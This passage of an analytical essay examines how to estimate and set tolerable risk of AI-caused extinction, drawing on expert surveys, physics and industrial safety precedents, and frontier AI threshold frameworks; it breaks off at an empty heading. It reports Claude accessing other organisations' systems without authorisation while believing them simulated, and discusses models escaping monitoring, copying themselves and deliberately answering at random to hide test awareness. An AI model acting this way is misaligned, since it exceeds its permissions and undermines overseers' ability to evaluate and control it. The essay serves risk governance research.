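Surveys collect degrees of belief directly. The largest well-known one, from 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published peer-reviewed work on AI, as Gizmodo reported. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the group that ran the survey, explains that it used four versions of the question about human extinction or something similar. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. According to the encyclopedia article *P(doom)*, the researchers asked in one version about extinction or similarly severe and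 permanent disempowerment within 100 years, and the mean was about 14%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave much higher answers. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

More recent forecasts define the event more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on shorter-term questions) conducted in May and June 2026. The survey counted an event as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of the world's population died within five years, and asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project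 in which AI systems make the forecasts. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to evaluate 24 risks.

Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* adds that he called the risk from existing models "low". He was concerned about future systems that might improve themselves beyond human control.

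| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | Median 0.08% by 2030, 2% by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | Median 1% by 2030, 10% by 2100 |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills roughly a billion people | Below 0.5% by 2030, below 5% by 2050 |
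| 272 experts, MIT and Queensland study | AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities, or causes mass harm that could kill millions | One in five within five years |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Above 10% within a decade |

Much of the spread in the estimates arises because they are for different events. The one-in-five figure covers dangerous capabilities as well as mass harm, so the event could happen without anyone dying. None of the surveys isolates loss of control, because people deliberately using AI to kill on a large scale could also count.

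But some of the disagreement is real. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 5% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least twice that probability to the death of everyone, within a much shorter time. Engels and colleagues list a still wider range of views on losing control of a superintelligence. Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton considered it the default outcome, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei estimated a 10% to 20% chance, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considered the probability negligible.

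In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tries to judge the risk from the arguments rather than from other people's estimates. He sorts the arguments into layers: the objections that occur to people first, the standard replies, the replies to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 his main objection was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now places most of his earlier objections in the first layer, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. His approach suggests why knowledgeable people can differ so much. Each new layer may reverse the previous conclusion, so a person's estimate depends partly on how many layers they have considered.

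### Comparing a rough estimate with a limit

People have to make decisions under uncertainty anyway, and a rough degree of belief can help. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so the calculation requires no estimate of the total risk. It still depends on an estimate of how much the work would help, which may be just as uncertain. A threshold is more demanding because someone must estimate the total risk to compare it with the limit.

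Even so, a very rough total can be good enough if it is far from the limit. The lowest expert median in the table is 0.08% by 2030. Spread over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, that is about 1 in 5,600 per year, or about 18,000 times a tolerance of 1 in 100 million. The median covers more than loss of control, and it applies to the whole world rather than to one model. But to meet that tolerance worldwide, loss of control would have to make up less than 1/18,000 of the estimated risk.

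Critics reply that the estimates could easily be wrong by that much. Gold (2026) responded to Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, writing that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no established field has a record of predicting one. He argues that the public will mistake such a number for an expert measurement. Harford notes that forecasters normally prove themselves by setting a deadline and seeing who was right, which is of little use when the forecast is human extinction. He also quotes Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that governments have to set priorities, and that they give little attention to alien invasion even though it can't be ruled out either.

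A forecaster's good record on other questions would help only a little. Forecasters can show that events they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. To show the same skill at 1 in 100 million, they would need hundreds of millions of resolved questions, by the rule of three. Survey answers also tend to be round percentages, and people who answer 1% may mean only that the event is unlikely but possible. Some researchers therefore prefer to rate scenarios as more or less plausible, without a number.

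The critics are right that such estimates cannot show that a system meets a very low limit. Anyone who gives a probability of 1 in 100 million must be almost certain that their reasoning contains no mistake, and nobody has reason to be that certain about a kind of system they have never seen. Concluding that a risk is too high requires much less certainty. A regulator who thinks there is a 1% chance of strict loss of control can see that the risk is far above the limit without knowing whether the true figure is 0.1% or 10%. People like LeCun would still reject the 1%, and no available test could show who is right.

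With a more lenient limit, the choice of whom to ask and how to combine their answers could determine whether the estimated risk exceeds the limit. In the 2023 survey, a limit of 10% over 100 years would be above the median answer in most versions of the question but below the mean of about 14%.

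## Deriving a tolerance from risks that society already accepts

Even people who agreed on the event and its probability would still need a tolerance to compare that probability with. Unlike aviation, AI has no accident rate to start from, so several writers have started from another risk that people already accept and adjusted the accepted probability for a harm as large as extinction. Physicists did this first, because they have occasionally had to ask whether an experiment might destroy the world.

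### Compton's three in a million

Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might start an unstoppable chain reaction in the air or the oceans. In an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

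Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced that figure. The Los Alamos analysis gave reasons from established physics not to expect such a reaction, but it contained no probability and no result from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in that work, about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

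Bethe was criticising the number as an estimate of the risk, but it could still be informative as a tolerance. Because Compton did not correct the article, Kent infers that he really did see three in a million as roughly the borderline. For a population of 8 billion, that would be 24,000 expected deaths. But this is one man's reported view, published 14 years later, of what was worth risking in a world war, and nobody had asked the public. The article apparently caused no controversy, but that is weak evidence of consent.

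### Expected deaths from a collider

A similar question arose around 2000 over a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The fear was that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think the collider could not make one. Busza et al. and Dar et al. also looked for astronomical evidence.

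Cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions for billions of years. If these collisions readily produced killer strangelets, the Moon would probably not have lasted 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would see stars turning into strange matter. Both groups used the absence of such events to calculate upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years. Dar and colleagues' main bound was 2 in 100 million. Busza and colleagues' revised bounds ran from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions.

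The true risk could have been zero, and Kent thought that current theory implied as much. But he argued that anyone who relied on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. With 6 billion people alive, Dar and colleagues' bound allowed

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120 expected deaths,

and the weakest of Busza and colleagues' bounds allowed 60,000.

To get from an average to a judgement, Kent used two standard assumptions. People are averse to risk, so a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome, and N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is then at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised a collider certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would draw the line somewhere below about ten. For the risk to be negligible,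 expected deaths would have to be well below one, so the probability would have to be well below

1 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Only the most optimistic of the bounds was lower than this, and it still allowed about an eighth of a death.

The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But the physicists' own interpretations of their bounds were worse. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 in 100 million per decade is consistent with a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Busza and colleagues at first described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and removed the remark after Kent objected.

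Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable bounds before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and involving experts with no stake in it. AI companies that choose their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments are doing roughly what he warned against.

### Scaling from radiation policy

Kent also derived a tolerance from a limit already in force. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm to health from a disposal site for solid nuclear waste stay below 1 in 100,000 per year, and that efforts to reduce it continue until it was below 1 in a million. The limits protected the people most at risk, typically between a few and a few hundred, and the accidents in question would usually kill fewer than ten. Kent took this to mean that a chance of more than 1 in a million per year of killing about five people was unacceptable. If the tolerance falls in proportion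 to the number of deaths, the limit for 6 billion is

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶,

or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent thought that an acceptable bound should be well below even this, because people are averse to large disasters.

Kent then added future lives. He assumed that ten billion people would be alive at any time, that each would live for a century, and that the Earth has a billion years left. This gives 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times his rounded figure for the present population, and lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year. Kent admitted that this step was controversial, though the Board's guidelines gave future people at least as much protection as those now alive.

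The weak point in Kent's argument is his reading of the original limit, which the Board applied to the risk for each person in an exposed group. Each person's risk of dying in an extinction equals the probability of the extinction, so a 1 in a million chance per year of killing everyone would expose nobody to more than a 1 in a million risk per year. Read as a limit on individual risk, the policy would tolerate a probability of extinction about a billion times higher than Kent's figure.

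Engineers therefore limit societal risk separately from individual risk. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, a death is rare, but with 10 million, about 100 people die each year, although no individual's risk has changed. Kent was surely right that a limit on extinction should take account of how many people die. But he needed a rule for how fast the tolerance should fall as the number of deaths rises, and the radiation policy did not contain one.

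### The asteroid test

Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed comparing artificial risks of extinction with one that society already accepts, the risk from asteroids. The probability that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth is about 1 in 100 million per year. Because humanity might survive the impact, Kent put the natural risk of extinction at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion per year or, in a stricter version, if it is very small compared with that. Dar and colleagues' main bound, spread evenly over ten years, is 2 in a billion per year, which narrowly fails the test.

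Kent rejected this reasoning because he saw no reason why one risk, which may already be distressingly high, should excuse another that people could easily avoid. Everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for arguing that natural deaths far outnumbered the deaths it caused. The test also depends on the asteroid risk being either unavoidable or small enough to tolerate, and by 2003 people were seriously considering countermeasures. Still, Kent acknowledged that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable, and he did not claim to have refuted it.

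His objections are strong when the test is used to permit a risk. People can hardly be said to accept the risk from asteroids, since they never had a choice about it. The natural rate may have a more modest use as a ceiling. An artificial risk far above it would make extinction much more likely than it has been for most of human history, and anyone who wants to impose such a risk should have to give a very good reason.

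### Russell's argument from nuclear meltdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has applied both kinds of comparison to AI. In December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said that the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people in all areas) should be no worse than the background risk from "asteroids and so on". PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as putting the risk that humanity would accept "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

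Russell gave a different derivation in an interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He argued that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

This makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. If limits scale in proportion to harm, that would be correct if a meltdown were as bad as 80 million to 800 million deaths. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, the same scaling would give a limit for extinction of about 1 in 8 trillion per year. Russell's range is therefore best understood as a generous maximum. That suits his aim of showing that AI exceeds even a lenient limit, but it is a poor basis for choosing the limit.

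The starting figure is also unsettled. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that, at a conference in Munich in January 2026, Russell put the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million per year, ten times higher than one in ten million, and left the figure for extinction at one in 100 million. His reported remarks also do not make clear whether the meltdown limit applies to each reactor or to all of them together. With 400 reactors, a limit of one in ten million for each would allow a 1 in 25,000 chance per year that at least one melts down, whereas a limit on extinction has to cover every source at once. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026) that same month, Russell said the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero.

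Russell also told Whitworth that "our AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The interview mentions estimates by AI executives of 10% to 25%, but gives no period for them, and his limit is a yearly one. The result depends on how many years the estimate covers:

| Period over which the risk is 10% | Equivalent yearly risk | Excess over 1 in 100 million | Excess over 1 in a billion |
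|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 10 million times | 100 million times |
| Ten years | About 1% | 1 million times | 10 million times |
| A hundred years | About 0.1% | 100,000 times | 1 million times |

Russell's claim matches a 10% risk spread over a century. According to Koch, Russell said in Munich that AI was off by a factor of 10 million. Comparing 10% directly with the yearly limit gives that factor, but it treats the whole risk as if it fell in a single year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, spread over those ten years, would give a factor of at least a million.

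The executives may not have meant extinction either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society as "doom". Most of the concern is about future systems rather than those in use, so "our AI systems" overstates the case. His broader conclusion holds up better than his arithmetic, because a 10% risk spread over a thousand years would still be about 10,000 times the more lenient limit.

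### Extending the regulators' line

Industrial safety regulators have a standard way to relate the number of deaths to the tolerated frequency. An F-N curve plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. A regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and an installation exceeds the limit if its curve goes above the line. The line is in effect a whole series of exceedance thresholds, one for every number of deaths. In its simplest form, as the TU Delft textbook gives it, the limit is

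F(N) = C / N^α,

where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. If α is 1, ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely, and the textbook calls the line risk neutral. If α is 2, they must be a hundred times less likely, and the line is risk averse.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this criterion on a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Reports on the installations went before Parliament, and ministers judged that the risk to people living nearby was just tolerable once improvements had been made.

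A line through that point has C = 50/5,000 = 0.01 if α is 1, and C = 50²/5,000 = 0.5 if α is 2. Extending it to the world's population gives

0.01 / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² per year for α = 1,

0.5 / (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹ per year for α = 2.

The two lines separate steadily on the way:

| Deaths | Tolerated frequency per year, α = 1 | Tolerated frequency per year, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
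| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

The choice of slope changes the tolerance by a factor of 20 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 160 million at extinction. Each extra 0.1 in the slope, α, makes the tolerance for extinction nearly seven times stricter. Ministers' acceptance of the risk at Canvey Island fixed only one point on the line, which isn't enough to determine its slope.

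HSE did not intend this kind of extrapolation. It cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. Human extinction is even less like an industrial accident, so the figure deserves little trust as a guide to how much extinction risk is tolerable.

Dutch regulators do specify a slope. Their line for hazardous installations has α = 2 and C = 0.001, so the limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths is 1 in 2.5 million per year, 500 times stricter than the British figure. The two lines differ in status, since Dutch authorities may permit an installation above theirs if they give reasons. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the Dutch line gives about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year. Neighbouring countries with similar industries thus set considerably different limits even for accidents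 that kill 50 people, before any extrapolation.

Dutch advisers on flood defences proposed another way to express aversion to large accidents, this time for a whole country. They add the expected number of deaths per year to k times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the number varies, and limit the total:

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β.

Here β reflects how voluntary and beneficial the activity is. For a factory imposed on its neighbours, β is 0.01, so the total may not exceed 1. An event with probability p that kills all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8 × 10⁹ × p and a standard deviation of about 8 × 10⁹ × √p. The highest tolerable p is then about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year with no aversion (k = 0) and about 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ per year with the proposed value, k = 3. The advisers never meant the formula for the whole world, but nearly all of its strictness here comes from k. Even a k of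 0.01 would lower the tolerance to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year.

### How far the answers spread

The methods give tolerances for extinction that differ by much more than uncertainty about asteroids or reactors could explain. For comparison, HSE's limit for an individual member of the public is 1 in 10,000 per year.

| Starting point | How the tolerance is adjusted | Tolerance for extinction |
|---|---|---|
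| HSE's limit on individual risk | Not adjusted for the number of deaths | 10⁻⁴ per year |
| Compton's reported view | None | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for one test |
| Meltdown, as Russell argues | 10 to 100 times stricter | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year |
| Asteroid test | None | About 10⁻⁹ per year |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths | In proportion to deaths | 10⁻¹² per year |
| Radiation policy, as Kent reads it | In proportion to deaths | 10⁻¹⁵ per year |
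| HSE's limit for 50 deaths | By the square of deaths | 10⁻²⁰ per year |
| Radiation policy, with future lives | In proportion to lives lost | 10⁻²² per year |
| Dutch limit for installations | By the square of deaths | 10⁻²³ per year |

Some of the spread comes from the starting points. The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of about 500 even though both have a slope of 2, and Kent's radiation limit is about a thousand times stricter than HSE's limit scaled in the same way. The larger differences come from the rule for adjusting the starting figure, especially how heavily it weights large disasters.

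Regulators have not settled how averse to be to accidents that kill many people at once, even for ordinary industrial hazards. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, quotes the principle that judgements about whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", but gives no figure for how much. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not forcing sites to reduce purely societal risks, though HSE asks them to take cheap measures voluntarily. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE concedes that comparing such hazards may require weights for factors such as irreversible effects on future generations, and that there are no generally agreed values for these weights.

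Extinction also differs from a very large industrial accident in a way that no slope can represent, because it leaves no one to mourn, rebuild and change the rules. Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Someone who thinks so wants the tolerance to drop sharply at the end of the line, where the number of deaths barely changes. Accepted industrial risks cannot settle the question, because none of them comes close to killing that many people.

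Scaling can still rule out some tolerances. Anyone who thinks the British limit for 50 deaths is fair, and agrees with Kent that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one, should reject a tolerance for extinction above about 10⁻¹² per year, unless the benefits justify a higher one. By that standard, even Russell's figures are 800 to 8,000 times too lenient. How much lower the tolerance should be depends on a judgement about extinction itself, which can't be derived from the risks people have accepted.

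## Thresholds proposed by frontier AI risk researchers

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tried to adapt the risk thresholds of older industries to frontier AI. They have written much more about how a developer should use a risk tolerance than about what the tolerance should be, and they mostly give no number for loss of control.

### Using a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold

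Most later work cites the proposal in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then map how a system's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level would become its capability threshold and the main basis for deciding whether to train or release a model.

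For loss of control, the company would decide how much risk to tolerate from what Koessler and colleagues call "rogue AI scenarios", work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and test its models for those abilities. Koessler and colleagues do not suggest a level, and they describe the danger as more speculative than cybercrime or biological weapons.

They argue for starting from risk because a capability threshold chosen on its own may restrict a harmless ability or allow a dangerous one. Companies have tended to ask whether an ability could cause a catastrophe and to neglect how likely that is. Capability thresholds for persuasion and autonomy that look equally strict may also allow very different amounts of risk, and nobody would notice without a common measure. Setting the risk limit in advance prevents a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable after seeing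 an awkward estimate. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to invent cheaper or more effective safeguards.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable, partly because researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable. Another objection is that people use general-purpose systems in so many ways that a developer can't foresee or be held responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that a regulator can specify which effects count, and that thresholds are most justified for single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company can be held responsible. An AI system escaping from its developer would fit that description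 well. Setting thresholds also requires difficult value judgements, but Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these implicitly every time they release a model.

They conclude that a risk threshold should inform decisions but not settle them. If the estimated risk exceeded the threshold, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. The company could also keep a capability threshold that the risk estimates suggest is too lenient, if it had good reason to distrust them. This is sensible for risks that people can estimate moderately well. For loss of control, though, a company will always have good reason to distrust the estimates, so it could always set them aside. Even a rough estimate can show that a risk is far too high, so it would be better if an estimate far above the tolerance were enough to stop a release,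 but one below it were never enough to permit a release.

### Pairing danger with safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) ties the risk tolerance more closely to decisions by translating it into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, usually by its score on a capability test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once a model reaches a set score on the test, its safeguards must reach a set level of effectiveness. If they can't, the developer must pause until they can.

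Where severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues propose describing a scenario in words and limiting its probability. For example, they suggest a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They illustrate the paired indicators with a fictional cyberattack example. A model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark would need a specified level of protection against theft, roughly to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

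A version for loss of control might go as follows, again with invented figures:

1. The developer sets a tolerance: a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per year that its model escapes to computers where the developer can't stop it.
2. It chooses a risk indicator: the model completes half of a set of test tasks that involve copying itself to other machines.
3. Experts estimate that a model at this level has a 1% chance per year of making a serious attempt to escape, and that half of such attempts would succeed if nothing intervened.
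4. The developer calculates the control indicator. If monitoring misses a share m of attempts, the yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × m. Keeping this to 0.0001 requires m to be at most 0.02, so monitoring must catch at least 98% of attempts.
5. The developer tests the monitoring on staged attempts. By the rule of three, 150 attempts without a miss would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 2%.

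The probabilities enter at step 3, and nobody knows how to measure the first of them, the 1% chance of an attempt. Changing it changes how good the safeguards have to be:

| Chance per year of an escape attempt | Highest share that monitoring may miss | Staged attempts needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Any (no monitoring needed) | 0 |
| 1% | 2% | 150 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 100% | 0.02% | 15,000 |

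With Russell's tolerance of 1 in 100 million and the original 1%, monitoring could miss at most 2 in every million attempts, and testing this would take 1.5 million staged attempts.

Campos and colleagues would estimate such probabilities by surveying experts, who would base their answers on measurements where possible. For example, experts might say which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Security experts can draw on long experience of criminals, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems deciding whether to escape. The staged attempts have a similar weakness, because people design them and a real attempt may look different. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence on how well AI safeguards work "severely limited", since many safeguards are new and some have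 no record of use in real conditions.

Tests of ability are also not enough once a model is capable of serious harm. The developer then needs positive evidence that the model won't cause it, which Campos and colleagues call an assurance process. One possible measure is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer. But in early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a process that gave strong guarantees for large language models, so Campos and colleagues ask developers only for a credible plan to develop one. This weakens their rule that a developer should pause if its safeguards fall short, because a plan for future safeguards doesn't reduce the present risk. They also warn that loss of control could happen during training, so a developer would have to track both indicators well before release.

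A risk tolerance for society as a whole would also have to be divided among developers. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among different abilities, but several developers would share a society-wide budget. Koessler and colleagues describe how risk was divided for US rocket launches. Regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. If 20 frontier models had equal shares of a worldwide tolerance of 1 in 100 million per year, each would be allowed a risk of 1 in 2 billion per year.

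### Tiers, scenarios and red lines

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, brought experts together to work towards a common standard. The resulting paper, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires, and repeating the sorting from before training until after release. Caputo and colleagues prefer to define tiers with numbers, but write that the severity of loss of control "seems difficult to estimate given the variance of potential outcomes".

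Where numerical thresholds fail, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios. The top tier would be a harmful scenario that has fully occurred, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. For loss of control, the top tier might be a model that spreads across outside computers and resists removal, and a lower tier might be a model that breaks into an outside system but remains easy to stop. Claude's unauthorised access to other organisations' systems might belong in that lower tier. An observer could check whether a tier had been reached without estimating any probability. However, the tiers measure what has already happened, and a model that concealed its aims might cause the full scenario without first showing any of the partial versions. If scenarios fail too, the fallback is a capability threshold.

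The Oxford proposal also includes a safety buffer, which should be larger where measurements are less certain. If an estimate could be 1,000 times too low, a developer with a tolerance of 1 in 100 million would need an estimate below 1 in 100 billion. Caputo and colleagues give no figure for loss of control.

A red line is an ability deemed unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so it requires no risk estimate. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of red lines from a March 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists. According to the list, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take actions that unduly increase its own power, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross a red line.

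In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. On average, respondents agreed that a company should pause if a model crosses a red line (1.27) and that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22). The average was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block release, mainly because respondents did not trust current methods of estimating risk. The results do not include a tolerable level of risk for loss of control. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may have made them look more widely accepted than they are.

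### A number for deception

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues consider the risk from autonomy intolerable if a model can copy itself, escape from its developer's computers or substantially accelerate AI research. They would set the actual limit several steps earlier, because a limit at self-copying would come too late. Ideally they would add a probability, and they offer a template in which a model's AI research speeds up progress in machine learning by y% and raises the likelihood of loss of control by z%, but they do not give values for y or z.

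Raman and colleagues set their threshold for deception at a model that can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. They are confident about this threshold but not about detecting when a model has crossed it, so they propose testing whether the model can tell a test from real use, an ability a deceptive model would need. A model that guesses would be right half the time. Unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned, they would treat a score of 60% or more as an intolerable risk that should lead the developer to stop scaling up the model.

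An outside evaluator could easily check this figure. On a test with equal numbers of both settings, a model that guessed would get at least 60 of 100 questions right only about 3% of the time, and with a few hundred questions a score that high would be very unlikely. But 60% is a test score, not a probability of harm, and Raman and colleagues offer it with low confidence. They note that a model that recognises tests could deliberately answer at random and stay at 50%. A model could also pass with 50% by mistaking every real setting for a test, which would make it dangerous. Claude made roughly that mistake when it broke into real systems that it believed were simulated.

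### The missing human baseline

The 60% figure is compared with random guessing. Researchers who study misuse have a more informative baseline. In a human-uplift study, volunteers plan a fictitious attack, some using only the internet and others also using an AI model, and experts grade the plans. Raman and colleagues would call the risk intolerable if a model raised an attacker's chance of success with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by at least 25 percentage points, for example from 5% to 30%. Researchers cannot run this kind of study for loss of control, because the group without an AI system would not face that risk.

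Koessler and colleagues address the difference by distinguishing dangers that AI makes worse from dangers that it creates. For cyberattacks, which already exist, a threshold should usually limit the increase in risk. A rogue AI is a new danger, so the natural thing to limit is the total risk. This makes the threshold easier to state because nobody has to agree on a baseline, but the experiment is still missing.

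A developer might prefer a baseline that makes its model look safer, such as the models its rivals have already released. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies compare their models with human performance, their own earlier models and competitors' models, and a moving baseline can conceal a growing total risk. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after 20 models could be 6.7 times as high, even though every developer has stayed within its limit. Koessler and colleagues add that if estimates account for what competitors will do, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For loss of control, a fair baseline would be a world without AI systems capable of escaping, where the risk is zero.

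### The temptation to estimate low

A threshold set in advance stops a company from moving the limit, but gives it a reason to lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues raise this objection, and the experts in the Oxford survey largely agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). An underestimate is harder to correct for loss of control than for aircraft, where crashes eventually show that the figure was too low. If a developer put the yearly risk of extinction at 1 in a billion when it was really 1 in 1,000, there would be a 97% chance that nothing would contradict the estimate for 30 years.

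One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to involve more assessors, including outsiders, and give each only part of the problem. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. For loss of control, different people could estimate the chance that a model tries to escape, that it is able to, and that the safeguards miss it. Dividing the work makes it harder for any one person to steer the result, but does not help if all the assessors are biased in the same direction. If five estimates are multiplied together and each is half what it should be, the result is too low by a factor of 32. Separate assessors may also overlook a single flaw that would defeat several safeguards.

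The stronger remedy is for a regulator to check the company's estimates or make its own. The regulator would need detailed evidence from the company, perhaps in the form of a safety case, and staff who understand the models. Relying on capability thresholds does not remove the temptation to skew risk estimates if the company uses those estimates to set the thresholds. It only makes the effect on the company's decisions less obvious.

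### Who should set the limit

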